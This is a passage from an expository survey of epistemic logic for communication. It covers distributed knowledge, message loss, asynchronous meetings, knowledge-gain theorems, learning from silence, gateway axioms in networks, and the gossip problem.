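Neither Alan nor Betty alone can work out who has the higher total, but they have distributed knowledge that it is Mary. If Alan considers logic irrelevant to the job and Betty considers philosophy irrelevant, they learn nothing even when they tell each other everything. They can agree only that John has better references, which both already knew, so he may get the job.

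The example shows that distributed knowledge is a poor predictor of what a committee will conclude if its members ignore one another's expertise, but the result depends heavily on which questions they ask. Suppose Alan and Betty each also want to know who has the higher total. By the definitions of Baltag and colleagues, sharing then makes it common knowledge that Mary does, even though Alan still doesn't learn the logic scores. In the original example, the committee falls short of its distributed knowledge only because neither member asks whose total is higher, which decides who is better.

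It is also debatable whether Alan lacks knowledge. Baltag and colleagues use "know" for information that an agent can act on. In a more ordinary sense, Alan knows Mary's logic score once Betty has told him, and chooses to disregard it. Their example from geology raises the same question. Long before Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, geographers had noticed that the two coasts of the Atlantic fit together, but they treated this as a coincidence. Baltag and colleagues conclude that the fit was not really "known". It seems at least as natural to say that geographers knew about it and drew no conclusion.

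The critique is strongest against the idea that distributed knowledge is what members *would* know after talking, an idea for which Moore sentences were already a problem. It does not affect Ågotnes and Wáng's reading, in which distributed knowledge belongs to a third party with access to everything the members know. A third party who cares about all three scores would know that Mary is better. Baltag and Smets, who co-wrote the critique, still use the standard notion for other purposes. Their *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) compares groups by what they have the potential to know collectively.

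### Messages that may not arrive

Suppose now that agents share everything they know and take in everything they receive, but some messages get lost. A communication pattern is a directed graph that shows who receives whose information in one round, regardless of what that information is. In *Communication Pattern Logic*, Castañeda and colleagues describe a round by the set of all patterns that might occur. (They call the whole set a "pattern" and each member a "communication graph".) Everybody knows the set, but each agent sees only which messages it receives.

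After the round, a possible situation consists of a world and the pattern that occurred. An agent can't tell two situations apart if it received messages from the same agents in both, and neither it nor any of those senders could tell the two worlds apart before the round.

For example, suppose Anne and Bill have again each seen only their own coin, and both coins show heads. Each then sends the other a message with everything they know, and one or both messages may get lost. There are four worlds, one for each way the coins can land, and four patterns, one for each combination of messages arriving or getting lost, so there are 16 possible situations.

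| Messages that arrive | Results Anne knows | Results Bill knows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | her own | his own |
| Only Anne's | her own | both |
| Only Bill's | both | his own |
| Both | both | both |

In all four cases, neither Anne nor Bill knows whether their own message arrived. So even when both messages arrive and both people know how the two coins landed, neither knows that the other does. If delivery had been certain, the results would have been common knowledge.

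What one person knows about the other depends on which communication patterns are possible, as well as on which one occurs. Suppose everybody knows that at least one of the two messages will arrive. If Anne receives nothing, she can infer that Bill has received her message. She knows only her own result, but she knows that Bill knows both. If she receives Bill's message, she knows both results, but she can't tell whether Bill does.

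Computer scientists use this set of patterns, the immediate snapshot, to model processors that share a memory. Each processor writes its data to the memory and then reads everything there. If Anne writes and reads before Bill writes, she finds only her own data, and he later finds hers and his. If they act at the same time, each finds the data of both.

Even a lost message can change what its sender knows. Before the round, Anne knew that Bill didn't know how her coin had landed. After sending a message that might have arrived, she no longer knows this. But if everybody knows that no message can arrive, the round changes nothing, and Castañeda and colleagues remark that it is as if nobody had sent one.

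The previous section's law for reading maps needs only one change to cover uncertain delivery. As before, α(B) is the set of agents whose information reaches at least one member of B in pattern α, including the members themselves. After α, group B has distributed knowledge of φ if and only if the agents in α(B) had distributed knowledge beforehand that φ would be true after α and after every other possible pattern in which each member of B receives messages from the same agents as in α. If only one pattern is possible, this is the old law.

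### Why patterns take up so little space

Logicians usually represent communication with action models, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. An action model lists the events that might happen, gives the formula that must be true for each event to happen, and shows which events each agent can't tell apart. A message's content therefore has to appear in the list.

*Communication Pattern Models* (Velázquez, Castañeda and Rosenblueth, 2021) compares action models with communication patterns on the coordinated attack problem, where one general sends another a message that may get lost. If the general might name any of x times for the attack, the natural action model needs x + 1 events, one for each message that could arrive and one for a lost message. Merging the x arrival events into one doesn't work, because the recipient then couldn't tell the messages apart. With communication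 patterns, two graphs are enough for any x. The update rule uses what the sender could already tell apart to determine what the recipient learns, so the modeller doesn't have to list the possible messages.

The gap between action models and communication patterns widens over several rounds of communication. In the second round, agents pass on what they received in the first, so there are more possible messages. Earlier action models for the immediate snapshot grew exponentially with the number of rounds. They also had the same structure as the model they were meant to produce, so one had to know the result before writing them down. By contrast, the set of communication patterns stays the same if the same losses are possible in every round.

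One can translate a set of patterns into an action model, but the translation is large and not always faithful. *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models* (Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues, 2023) uses one event for each pair of a pattern and an assignment of truth values to the atoms. With three patterns and ten atoms, there are 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 events.

The translation is correct if agents can tell worlds apart only by the values of their own atoms, as is the case before anyone has communicated. It can fail in round 2, when Anne also learns from Bill's message whether hers reached him in round 1. The events in the action model specify only the values of atoms, so this information is lost. A different translation would not solve the problem, because no finite action model has the same effect as the immediate snapshot in every model.

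An action model can also let Anne tell Bill just one of two facts she knows, whereas a pattern gives him everything or nothing. A single set of patterns can't always replace two rounds. Two immediate snapshots turn the four worlds of the coin example into 36 different situations, but two agents have only four possible patterns, so one round can produce at most 16. The composition law for reading maps, which compresses any series of rounds into one, therefore fails when delivery is uncertain.

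### Hidden recipients and unknown rules

Email creates further kinds of uncertainty. A recipient can't see who has received a blind copy, so Sietsma (2012), in *Logics of Communication and Knowledge*, notes that a reflective reader will allow for recipients not listed in the message. The sender, for her part, may not know whether anyone has read it. Sietsma therefore distinguishes potential knowledge of a message, which agents have once somebody has sent it to them, from definitive knowledge, which they have once they have also confirmed receiving it. (This differs from what Roelofsen calls potential knowledge, which concerns what a group could make common knowledge.)

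Agents may also be unsure of the rules that others follow. The two mothers in an earlier example could learn something from the phone's silence only because they knew that a girl alone at the playground was supposed to call.

Wang and colleagues include such rules in their logic. Each state of their model records the protocol in force, which specifies the sequences of actions that agents may still carry out. Announcing a new protocol is itself an action, and it can't be reduced to announcing a fact, even the fact that the agents *could* follow the protocol from now on, because it also stops them from doing anything else. Wang and colleagues stress that it is crucial whether the protocol is common knowledge among the agents who carry it out. If it is, the agents can draw conclusions from the actions it rules out.

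The logic also separates having a message from knowing that somebody has it. Cath may know that Anne has a password without having the password herself. A model built only from possible worlds would need a world for every password Anne might have, while this logic needs only the basic statement "Anne has the password".

### Meetings that nobody else notices

When messages may get lost, everybody at least knows that a round has taken place. Balbiani and colleagues' 2026 logic of resolving asynchronous distributed knowledge also drops this assumption. It keeps Ågotnes and Wáng's meetings, but people notice only the ones they attend. There is no clock, so anyone who isn't at a meeting must allow for any number of meetings elsewhere.

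Suppose world 1 is actual, and Anne and Bill meet while Cath is away. In the synchronous version, Cath sees that they are meeting but doesn't hear what they say. In the asynchronous version, she can't tell whether they have met. The table shows which statements are true immediately after the meeting.

| Statement | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Anne and Bill both know q. | true | true |
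| Anne knows that Bill knows q. | true | true |
| Cath knows q. | false | false |
| Cath knows that if p is true, Anne knows whether q is true. | true | false |
| Anne knows that Cath does not know q. | true | false |

The two versions are the same in who knows which ground formulas, but differ in what people know about each other's knowledge. In the asynchronous version, Cath doesn't notice the meeting, so she stays unsure what Anne knows.

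Anne even loses some knowledge. Before the meeting, she knew that Cath didn't know q, because nobody could have worked out q without Anne's information. Now Bill has that information, and for all Anne knows, he has already met Cath.

### Which axioms fail

Ågotnes and Wáng give two axioms relating what a group C will know after group B meets to what agents know beforehand. Both fail in the asynchronous logic.

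| Case | Synchronous axiom |
|---|---|
| B and C have no member in common | R_B D_C φ ↔ D_C R_B φ |
| B and C have a member in common | R_B D_C φ ↔ D_{B∪C} R_B φ |

The axiom for separate groups fails when, for example, B is Anne and Bill, C is Cath alone, and φ is "if p is true, Anne knows whether q is true". Cath knows that φ would be true if Anne and Bill met, so the right-hand side is true. But she doesn't notice when they meet, so she doesn't come to know φ, and the left-hand side is false. The asynchronous logic has a simpler law for this case, R_B D_C φ ↔ D_C φ, which means that a meeting doesn't change what people who aren't there know.

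Balbiani and colleagues use an example with four agents to show that the axiom fails for overlapping groups, but our three are enough. Let B be Anne and Bill again, let C be Bill alone, and let φ be "Cath does not know q". Before the meeting, Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge that φ will be true immediately after it, because Cath won't have met either of them. After the meeting, Bill doesn't know φ, because Anne might have met Cath in the meantime.

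Without these two axioms, one can no longer answer every question about later knowledge by checking a formula in the original model.

### Why the model needs histories again

Ågotnes and Wáng's model didn't need to record past meetings because the updated relations, which show which worlds each person can tell apart, contained everything that mattered. When meetings go unnoticed, the relations are no longer enough. Suppose Anne and Bill meet, then Bill and Cath, and then Anne and Bill again. After the second meeting, all three know q, but Anne doesn't know that Cath does. At the third, Anne learns from Bill that he has met Cath, so she now knows that Cath knows q. But this meeting doesn't help anyone tell any two of the four worlds apart, so a model that recorded only the relations would show no change.

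Balbiani and colleagues evaluate formulas at a world together with a history of meetings, much as Pacuit and Parikh use a history of readings. An agent who misses a meeting can't tell the history that includes it from the one that doesn't. Agents who attend a meeting pool what they know about both the world and earlier meetings.

Such uncertainty can persist even after everyone has all the information about the world. With three or more agents, someone may still learn something from another meeting of only part of the group, however many such meetings have already taken place. A single meeting of the whole group, however, makes it common knowledge that everyone has everyone's information.

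This makes the proof system more complicated. To show that Bill knows φ after a series of meetings, one must show that φ holds after every history that he can't tell from the actual one, and there are infinitely many of these. Balbiani and colleagues' complete axiomatisation therefore contains a rule with infinitely many premises. They don't know whether a finite system exists, or whether a computer can always decide if a formula is satisfiable. They don't even know whether every formula that is always true before any meeting takes place remains true after any series of meetings.

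## Must knowledge travel along a path of messages?

The models so far describe what agents will know after sharing information. One can also reason backwards from what someone knows to the communication that must have taken place, as Parikh did when he concluded that Kosaraju had refereed his paper. In Pacuit and Parikh's chain of three agents, for example, agent 1 could know p only if agent 2 knew it too. How far such conclusions hold depends on whether the agents have clocks and whether the information could have taken another route.

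### Learning without a clock

*How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) considers networked computer processes that have no clocks and can influence one another only through messages, which may take any length of time to arrive. Each process has a history of the messages it has sent and received and the steps it has taken on its own, and it can't tell two situations apart if its history is the same in both. A group's knowledge, in Chandy and Misra's sense, is distributed knowledge by the intersection definition.

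Suppose agent 3 has an alarm that may go off at any time, and agent 1 later knows that it has gone off. Chandy and Misra's knowledge-gain theorem implies that a chain of messages must have run from 3 to 1 after the alarm. The chain may be a single message or pass through other agents.

To see why, suppose there is no such chain. Delete from the record of events the alarm, everything agent 3 did afterwards, and every event reachable from these by a chain of messages. The remaining events could still have happened, because every message received in them was also sent. Agent 1's history is unchanged, since no chain reached it. So agent 1 can't tell the actual situation from one without an alarm, and doesn't know that the alarm went off.

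The theorem also covers knowledge about knowledge. Suppose agent c does not know φ at first, and later a knows that b knows that c knows φ. Then a chain of messages must have passed through c, b and a, in that order, between the two times. Chandy and Misra show that without such a chain, one could get from the later situation back to the earlier one in three steps, the first unnoticed by a, the second by b and the third by c. After the first step, b would still know that c knows φ. After the second, c would still know φ, and the third would not change this. So c would know φ in the earlier situation, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number of agents.

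The table shows what this requires if three agents can all send messages to one another.

| What is true later | Route the chain must take |
|---|---|
| 1 knows that the alarm went off. | from 3 to 1 |
| 1 knows that 2 knows it. | from 3 through 2 to 1 |
| 2 knows that 1 knows it. | from 3 through 1 to 2 |
| 3 knows that 1 knows that 2 knows it. | from 3 through 2, then through 1, and back to 3 |

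If 3 tells 1 and 2 about the alarm separately, both know about it, but neither knows that the other does. In Pacuit and Parikh's chain, 2 can never know that 1 knows, because 1 cannot send messages back.

A fact is local to some agents if only their actions can change it. The theorem implies that a group can gain distributed knowledge of a fact local to outsiders only if a member receives a message from outside the group. Messages between members never add to this knowledge.

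Agents can also lose knowledge here because facts, unlike the ground formulas of earlier sections, can change. Chandy and Misra describe five processes in a row that pass a single token back and forth, starting from the left end. When the middle process has the token, it knows that its left neighbour knows that the leftmost process does not have it. The neighbour can't lose this knowledge until the middle process sends it a message (here, the token). Chandy and Misra also prove that a process can't keep exact track of a fact that another process can change. It must be unsure about the fact at the moment the fact changes.

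A crashed process sends no messages, so no chain of messages can start from it after the crash, and the other processes can never know that it crashed. Chandy and Misra use this to prove that detecting failures requires time-outs, which work only if there are limits on how long processes and messages can take.

### Learning from silence

With such limits and a shared clock, agents can know much more. Ben-Zvi's *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) illustrates this with a suspended bank account. Charlie will make a deposit at an unpredictable time, and Bob, at the bank, will reactivate the account as soon as he hears about the deposit. Alice has a cheque from Charlie and will be fined if she cashes it before the account is reactivated, so she needs to know that Bob knows about the deposit. Without clocks, she could know this only through a chain of messages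 from Charlie through Bob to Alice.

Suppose instead that everybody has the same calendar, and that letters from Charlie take at most 10 days to reach Bob and at most 12 to reach Alice. On day 0, Charlie makes the deposit and sends dated letters to both. Bob's arrives on day 2 and Alice's on day 4. On day 9, Alice still can't rule out that Bob's letter is on its way. On day 10, she knows that he has it, although he has sent her nothing.

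Bob now has a supervisor, Susan, whose letters take at most four days to reach him. She hears from Charlie on day 3 and immediately writes to Bob and Alice. Her letter reaches Alice on day 8. Alice can work out that Bob must have heard by day 7, so she can cash the cheque on day 8.

In another version, Susan writes to Alice every day *until* she hears about the deposit, and these letters take at most five days. Susan hears on day 2, tells Bob and stops writing to Alice. If Susan had not heard, a letter dated day 2 would have reached Alice by day 7. Since none has come, Alice knows that Susan has heard about the deposit and that Bob must have heard by day 6. Alice can cash the cheque on day 7 even though nobody has sent her news of the deposit.

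This inference fails if Susan might have fallen ill. According to *Silence* (2018), processes that know at most f of them can crash can still learn from silence, but only from the silence of at least f + 1 processes. If at most one person at the bank can fall ill, Alice needs a second supervisor who follows the same rule as Susan. When both stop writing, at least one of them must be well and have heard about the deposit. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) notes that nobody had yet fully characterised how silence can transfer information.

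### Centipedes and brooms

*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) uses two relations between points to describe what must have happened in such cases, where a point is an agent at a particular time.

- **Bound guarantee**, (i, t) ⇢ (j, t′): a message that i sends at time t is certain to reach j by time t′, perhaps through other agents. This depends only on the network and its maximum delivery times.
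- **Syncausality**, (i, t) ⇝ (j, t′): a series of steps leads from i at time t to j at time t′. A step can be waiting, an actual message or a "null message". An agent sends a null message, an idea of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, by *not* sending an actual one. It arrives when the actual message would have been due at the latest.

If something unpredictable happens to i at time t, then j can know about it at time t′ only if (i, t) ⇝ (j, t′). So knowledge still has to travel along a path of channels, even if nobody sends an actual message along some of them. If the network has no path from i to j, then j can't learn about the event, even with a clock. The condition doesn't apply to events that everybody can predict. If Charlie had promised to make the deposit on day 0, nobody would have to tell Alice.

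For Alice to know at time t′ that Bob knows about the deposit, there must be a point θ that meets two conditions:

(Charlie, 0) ⇝ θ ⇝ (Alice, t′) and θ ⇢ (Bob, t′)

News of the deposit passes through θ on its way to Alice, and a message sent from θ would certainly have reached Bob by then.

| What happens | θ | Bob is certain to have heard by | The news from θ reaches Alice on | Alice knows that Bob knows on |
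|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie writes to both | Charlie on day 0 | day 10 | day 4 | day 10 |
| Susan writes to both | Susan on day 3 | day 7 | day 8 | day 8 |
| Susan stops writing to Alice | Susan on day 2 | day 6 | day 7 | day 7 |

Longer statements, such as "Alice knows that Bob knows that Dana knows", require a series of such points, one for each person between Charlie and Alice. Ben-Zvi and Moses call this structure a centipede. Its body is the path from Charlie to Alice, and each leg is a guarantee that the news has reached one of the others.

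The proof that a centipede is necessary relies on what would have happened if every message outside Alice's view had taken as long as possible. In the first example, Alice would have seen the same things by day 9, but Bob would not yet have heard. So she can't know on day 9 that he has.

An ordinary chain of messages is also a centipede. If Bob tells Alice about the deposit himself, θ is Bob at the time he writes to her. A shared clock doesn't help if messages can take arbitrarily long, because no guarantee then extends from one agent to another. Ben-Zvi shows that centipedes then reduce to Chandy and Misra's chains. But if everybody knows exactly how long each message takes, Charlie on day 0 can serve as θ for everyone.

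For the deposit to be *common* knowledge in a group, a single point θ must guarantee that the news has reached every member. Ben-Zvi and Moses call this structure a broom. In the first example, if the only channels are those from Charlie, Alice knows on day 10 that Bob knows. But Bob doesn't yet know that Alice knows, because her letter could take until day 12. On day 12, the deposit becomes common knowledge between them. The proof starts from the fact that common knowledge includes nested knowledge of any depth, which requires centipedes of any length. Because only finitely many days have passed, one point in a long enough centipede must provide the guarantees for the whole group.

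Guarantees also let agents know what others *will* know. On day 0, Charlie knows that Bob will know about the deposit by day 10, whereas without a clock, Charlie would have to wait for a reply. Ben-Zvi and Moses (2012), in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, show that this can reverse who has to know about whom. Suppose that once Charlie has paid, a customer must sign a contract and a merchant must deliver the goods no more than five days after the signature. The merchant can't wait to hear about the signature, because the news could take a week to arrive. The customer therefore needs to know, when signing, that the merchant will have heard about the payment within the next five days.

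### Gateways

Chandy and Misra's theorem gives the order in which a chain must visit the agents named in a statement about knowledge. The layout of the network can also show that someone not named in the statement must know something. Naumov and Tao (2016), in *Knowledge in Communication Networks*, study this for observers who each see everything sent in either direction over one channel. In their logic, K_e φ (which they write with a box instead of a K) means that any observer of channel e knows φ once all communication is over.

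A protocol gives each agent rules that concern only the messages on that agent's own channels. A run is a list of what every channel carried. For a channel e, K_e φ is true in a run if φ is true in every run that the protocol allows where e carried the same messages.

A channel g is a gateway between two sets of channels, A and B, if every path that starts with a channel in A and ends with one in B contains g. In this network, the double lines are pairs of parallel channels, and m′ is a gateway between the channels on its left and those on its right:

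```
p ---m--- q ===k,c=== u ---m'--- v ===k',c'=== s ---m''--- t
                           |
        side A            cut              side B
```

The Gateway axiom is

K_e (φ → ψ) → (φ → K_g ψ)

where g is a gateway between A and B, e is in A, φ is about channels in A, and ψ is about channels in B. A formula is about certain channels if every basic statement outside the K operators describes one of them and every outermost K belongs to a listener on one of them.

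If φ is trivially true, the axiom reduces to K_e ψ → K_g ψ, so a listener on the gateway knows everything that a listener on one side knows about the other. The proof takes any run that the listener on g can't tell from the actual one and combines its B side with the A side of the actual run. The two runs agree on g, and each agent's channels all come from a single run, so the combined run obeys every agent's rules. The listener on e can't tell the combined run from the actual one, so ψ must be true in the combined run. Since ψ is about side B, it must also be true in the run that supplied side B.

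For a valid instance, suppose q encrypts the five-bit message on m with a random key, then sends the key over k and the encrypted message over c. Agent u decrypts it and sends the result over m′. Then v and s do the same, and s sends the result over m″. Each of the four encryption and decryption steps may get one bit wrong. Suppose m carries 01001 and m′ carries 11101. The message on m″ can differ from the one on m in at most four bits, so a listener on m can rule out only 10110 on m″, because it differs in all five. By the axiom, a listener on m′ can rule it out too. This is correct, because 11101 and 10110 differ in three bits, and the last two steps can change only two.

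The formula φ adds other facts about side A. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, so m and m″ always carry the same message. A listener on k sees only a random key, but knows that if m carries 01001, so does m″. The axiom then implies that if m carries 01001, a listener on m′ knows that m″ carries 01001.

Treating k as a gateway between m and m′ gives an invalid instance of the axiom. Suppose there are no mistakes, m carries 01001, the key on k is 10000, and the encrypted message on c is 11001. A listener on m knows that m′ carries 01001. A listener on k does not, and neither does a listener on c, because without the key, 11001 could stand for any message. The axiom doesn't apply because a path from m to m′ can avoid k by using c, or avoid c by using k.

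The listeners on k and c do have *distributed* knowledge of the message, because the key and the encrypted message together determine it. The splicing argument shows more generally that if several channels together separate A from B, the listeners on them have distributed knowledge of anything that a listener on one side knows about the other. Naumov and Tao's language can't express this, because it has no operator for distributed knowledge.

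The Gateway axiom, together with the usual axioms and rules for individual knowledge, is sound and complete for any connected network. So if a formula is not provable, some protocol on that network makes it false. Naumov and Tao suggest using this result to design protocols for networks whose layout is fixed. Given a list of security requirements, a designer can either prove that no protocol meets them all or construct one that does.

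### What depends on the protocol

An earlier paper by Kane and Naumov (2013), *Epistemic Logic for Communication Chains*, deals only with networks in a straight line, but its main example makes it easy to see what depends on the protocol. In their version of the game Telephone, one person picks a four-letter word a. The next changes at most one letter and passes on the result, b. The next again changes at most one letter and passes on c. The words might be "byte", "bite" and "cite". Both of these formulas are true in every run of the game:

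- K_b (a ≠ book) → K_b (c ≠ book)
- K_a (c ≠ book) → K_b (c ≠ book)

The first claim depends on the rules of the game. If the last player could replace the whole word, someone who saw only b might know that a was not "book" without knowing anything about c. The second claim follows from the Gateway axiom and is true for every protocol on this line, because information about c can reach a listener on a only through b.

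Another of Kane and Naumov's axioms says that if φ is about one side of a channel and ψ is about the other, a listener on that channel can know "φ or ψ" only by knowing φ or knowing ψ. Otherwise, one could splice a run where φ is false with a run where ψ is false, and the listener couldn't rule out the combined run, where both are false. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Pacuit and Parikh's agents can know "p or q" without knowing which is true, since both facts can come from the same side. Naumov and Tao later derived this principle from their more general Gateway axiom.

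People often send secret messages over a single cable, even though gateways may seem to make secrecy impossible. If the sender and receiver agreed on a key beforehand, the cable is not a gateway in Naumov and Tao's sense. Their protocols can relate what different agents send only through channels, so the earlier agreement has to appear in the graph as another channel. Public-key encryption needs no earlier agreement, and it works in practice because breaking it takes too much computation. It would not stop the listeners in this logic, because they know every consequence of what they see.

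The graph alone can show only that information could not have reached somebody, or could not have reached them without somebody else knowing it. Whether a message or a silence informs anyone depends on the protocol. For example, if Susan never wrote to Alice, Alice would learn nothing from her silence. Ben-Zvi proves that centipedes are also sufficient if all agents remember everything and, at every step, send everything they know to all their neighbours.

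## How many messages does it take until everyone knows everything?

If all agents keep sending everything they know to all their neighbours, information spreads as fast as the network allows, but many messages contain nothing new. In the gossip problem, the goal is to use as few messages as possible. Each of n people starts with a secret that nobody else knows. They talk by telephone, two at a time, and in every call both share all the secrets they know. The problem is to find the minimum number of calls needed for everyone to learn every secret. A. Boyd posed it, and West (1979), in *A Class of Solutions to the Gossip Problem*, notes that mathematicians solved it four times within a year.

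### The fewest possible calls

Two people need one call and three people need three. Four people need only four calls, if they call in the right order. Suppose Anne, Bill, Cath and Dana start with the secrets a, b, c and d.

| Call | Anne has | Bill has | Cath has | Dana has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | b | c | d |
| Anne and Bill | a, b | a, b | c | d |
| Cath and Dana | a, b | a, b | c, d | c, d |
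| Anne and Cath | all | a, b | all | c, d |
| Bill and Dana | all | all | all | all |

A fifth person, Ed, adds two calls. He calls Anne before the others begin, so that she passes on his secret with hers, and calls her again after they finish. Every further person also adds two calls, so 2n − 4 calls are enough for n people when n is at least 4, or 16 calls for ten people.

It is harder to prove that fewer calls never work. Tijdeman (1971), in *On a Telephone Problem*, Hajnal, Milner and Szemerédi (1972), in *A Cure for the Telephone Disease*, and Baker and Shostak (1972), in *Gossips and Telephones*, all did so in different ways. Baker and Shostak suppose that some group of more than four people could manage with 2n − 5 calls or fewer. They take the smallest such group and derive a contradiction:

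1. Nobody in this group hears their own secret from someone else. If Anne did, her secret would have travelled round a loop of calls and back to her. We could then remove Anne and let the others on the loop take turns handling her remaining calls. This saves the first and last calls of the loop, so a group with one person fewer could also beat 2n − 4.
2. After Anne's last call, both she and the person she talked to have every secret. If that person then called somebody else, the somebody else would hear their own secret. So each last call is the last for both people. Likewise, each first call is the first for both. First and last calls therefore number n/2 each, which leaves at most n − 5 middle calls.
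3. With so few middle calls, the people fall into at least five clusters that no middle call connects.
4. Anne's secret can spread only through her own cluster and that of the person in her first call. Other secrets can reach her only through her own cluster and that of the person in her last call. The middle calls in at least two clusters are therefore useless to her.
5. It takes at least n − 1 calls to spread Anne's secret and at least n − 1 to inform her. By step 1, only her own calls can do both. If she takes part in v calls, and u calls are useless to her, there are at least 2n − 2 − v + u calls altogether. Since there are at most 2n − 5, v is at least u + 3.
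6. Everyone therefore takes part in at least three calls, including a middle one, so every cluster contains a call. This makes u at least 2 and v at least 5. But if everyone takes part in five calls, there are at least 5n/2 calls, which is more than 2n − 5.

Hajnal and colleagues proved, more generally, that after n + k − 4 calls, at most k people know every secret. So if a group stops one call short of the minimum, at least one person is still missing a secret.

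### When some people can't call each other

The minimum also depends on who can call whom. If the graph of possible calls is connected, 2n − 3 calls are enough. The group picks a tree of links that includes everyone, passes the secrets along it to one person, and then passes them back out. Each direction takes n − 1 calls, but the last call inwards gives two people every secret, so it also serves as the first call outwards.

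If the graph contains a cycle of four people, 2n − 4 calls are enough. The others pass their secrets to these four, who use the schedule in the table and then pass everything back. West reported as a conjecture that graphs without such a cycle need 2n − 3 calls, and *Simple epistemic planning* (2016) states it as an established result. Five people in a ring therefore need seven calls, while five people who can all call one another need six.

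Letters carry information only one way. West credits Harary and Schwenk, and also Golumbic, with proving that the minimum is 2n − 2 letters if the directed graph is strongly connected. Fewer are not enough because each of the other n − 1 people must send a letter before anyone can have every secret. A letter informs only its recipient, so when the first person has every secret, the other n − 1 each still need to receive at least one more letter. A telephone call can give two people their last missing secrets at once, but two-way calls save only two messages in total.

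Using fewer messages can take longer. In the earlier one-way ring of four agents, every agent read a neighbour in each of three rounds, which makes 12 readings. Six readings are enough if the agents read one at a time in the right order, but that takes six steps instead of three.

### When nobody is in charge

All these schedules need a planner who tells people when to call. In a distributed protocol, each person decides whom to call using only their own information. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Gossip*, compare several such protocols, including these two:

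- **Call anyone:** you may call anyone whose number you have.
- **Learn new secrets:** you may call someone whose number you have only if you don't yet have their secret.

The next caller is chosen at random. People may not know how many others there are, so they may be unable to tell when they have every secret. The process reaches a point where nothing changes any more.

If everyone has everyone's number, "learn new secrets" always succeeds, but the number of calls can be anything from 2n − 4 to n(n − 1)/2. Four people may follow the four-call schedule, or they may take six calls, with Anne calling Bill, Cath and Dana in turn, then Bill calling Cath and Dana, and finally Cath calling Dana. Every caller learns something new in those six calls. Under "call anyone", Anne could call Bill forever, so researchers usually assume fairness, meaning that a call that keeps being possible eventually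 takes place. On average, both protocols then take on the order of n log n calls.

In both protocols, whether a call is allowed depends at most on which secrets the caller has. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) proves that in a star, where everybody can talk only to one central person, no protocol of this kind can guarantee that everyone gets every secret and the calls then stop. Suppose Bill is in the centre, with Anne and Cath on either side. If Anne talks to Bill first and Cath talks to him next, Anne has to talk to him again to get Cath's secret. If the rule lets Anne call when she has only her own secret and Bill's, she could call again straight after the first call and keep calling forever. If it lets Bill call her once he has all three secrets, he could also keep calling forever, because the set of secrets he has no longer changes.

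The rules of an epistemic protocol can depend on what callers know about other people's knowledge. For example, a rule might let you call someone only if you know that they can tell you a new secret.

### When telephone numbers spread too

In dynamic gossip, people exchange telephone numbers as well as secrets, so the graph grows as they talk. A link from Anne to Bill means that Anne has Bill's number. That link lets only Anne start a call, but after the call both have all the numbers and secrets that either had before.

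Suppose Anne has Bill's number, Bill has Cath's, and nobody has any other numbers. They follow the rule "learn new secrets". If Anne calls Bill first, she gets Cath's number from him. Bill then calls Cath, Anne calls Cath, and everyone has every secret. But if Bill calls Cath before Anne calls Bill, they get stuck. Cath has neither Anne's secret nor her number. Anne and Bill have Cath's number, but they already have her secret, so the rule doesn't let them call her.

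If Bill knew the graph and knew that everyone was following this rule, he could foresee the problem and wait for Anne's call. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (2019) develops protocols that use such reasoning. Protocol-dependent knowledge is what someone knows on the assumption that everyone follows a given protocol.

In other graphs no order works. Suppose Anne and Cath both have Bill's number, and nobody has any other numbers.

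| Call | Anne has | Bill has | Cath has |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | b | c |
| Anne calls Bill | a, b | a, b | c |
| Cath calls Bill | a, b | all | all |

Anne doesn't know Cath's secret but has only Bill's number, and she can't call him again because she already knows his secret. Bill and Cath could help her, but they can't call anyone because they already know every secret. If Cath calls first, she gets stuck in the same way.

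Either of two other rules would solve this. Under "call anyone", Anne can call Bill again. Under "call once", which lets two people talk only if they haven't talked before, Cath can call Anne, whose number she got from Bill. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues worked out exactly which graphs each rule succeeds on.

| Protocol | Always succeeds on | Can succeed on |
|---|---|---|
| Call anyone | weakly connected graphs, with fairness | weakly connected graphs |
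| Call once | weakly connected graphs | weakly connected graphs |
| Learn new secrets | suns | weakly connected graphs that are not bushes or double bushes |

A graph is weakly connected if its links join everyone into one network when we ignore their direction. No protocol can succeed without this, because a call never connects two separate networks. The other graphs are:

- **Sun:** a weakly connected graph in which all the people who have someone else's number can reach one another by following links.
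- **Bush:** a tree whose links all lead towards one person, the root. Everyone else has exactly one other person's number, and at least two people have the root's.
- **Double bush:** two bushes that share one person, who has the numbers of both roots and whose own number nobody else has.

The graph in the table is the smallest bush, and larger ones fail for the same reason. At any point, each person in a bush has the number of at most one person whose secret they don't know, and after talking to the root they have none. So the first person to call the root can't make any more calls. Anyone who later calls that person is from the same branch and can't pass on the secrets that person still lacks from another branch. But adding any missing link to a bush makes success possible. For example, if Bill also has Anne's number, Cath can call Bill, Bill can call Anne, and Cath can then call Anne.

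### Knowing that everyone knows

After the four calls in the first table, everyone has every secret, but they don't necessarily know that everyone does. Suppose there was no planner, and people hear a clock tick at every call but learn nothing else about calls they aren't in. In the third call, Anne finds that Cath has Dana's secret, so she can infer that the second call was between Cath and Dana. But as far as she knows, the fourth could have been between any two of Bill, Cath and Dana. If it was between Bill and Cath, Dana is still missing two secrets.

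Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, call someone who knows every secret an expert, and someone who knows that everyone is an expert a super expert. If people exchange only secrets, it takes at least n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 calls to make everyone a super expert. Two earlier results explain this number when there is no clock. The first, from Hajnal and colleagues, is that nobody can be an expert after only n − 2 calls. The second is that everyone can become a super expert only if each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has a call that leaves both people experts.

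Four people can do this in eight calls. First Anne calls Bill and Cath calls Dana. Then each of the six pairs has a call, starting with Anne and Cath, followed by Bill and Dana. Ten people need 53 calls, compared with 16 just to make everyone an expert.

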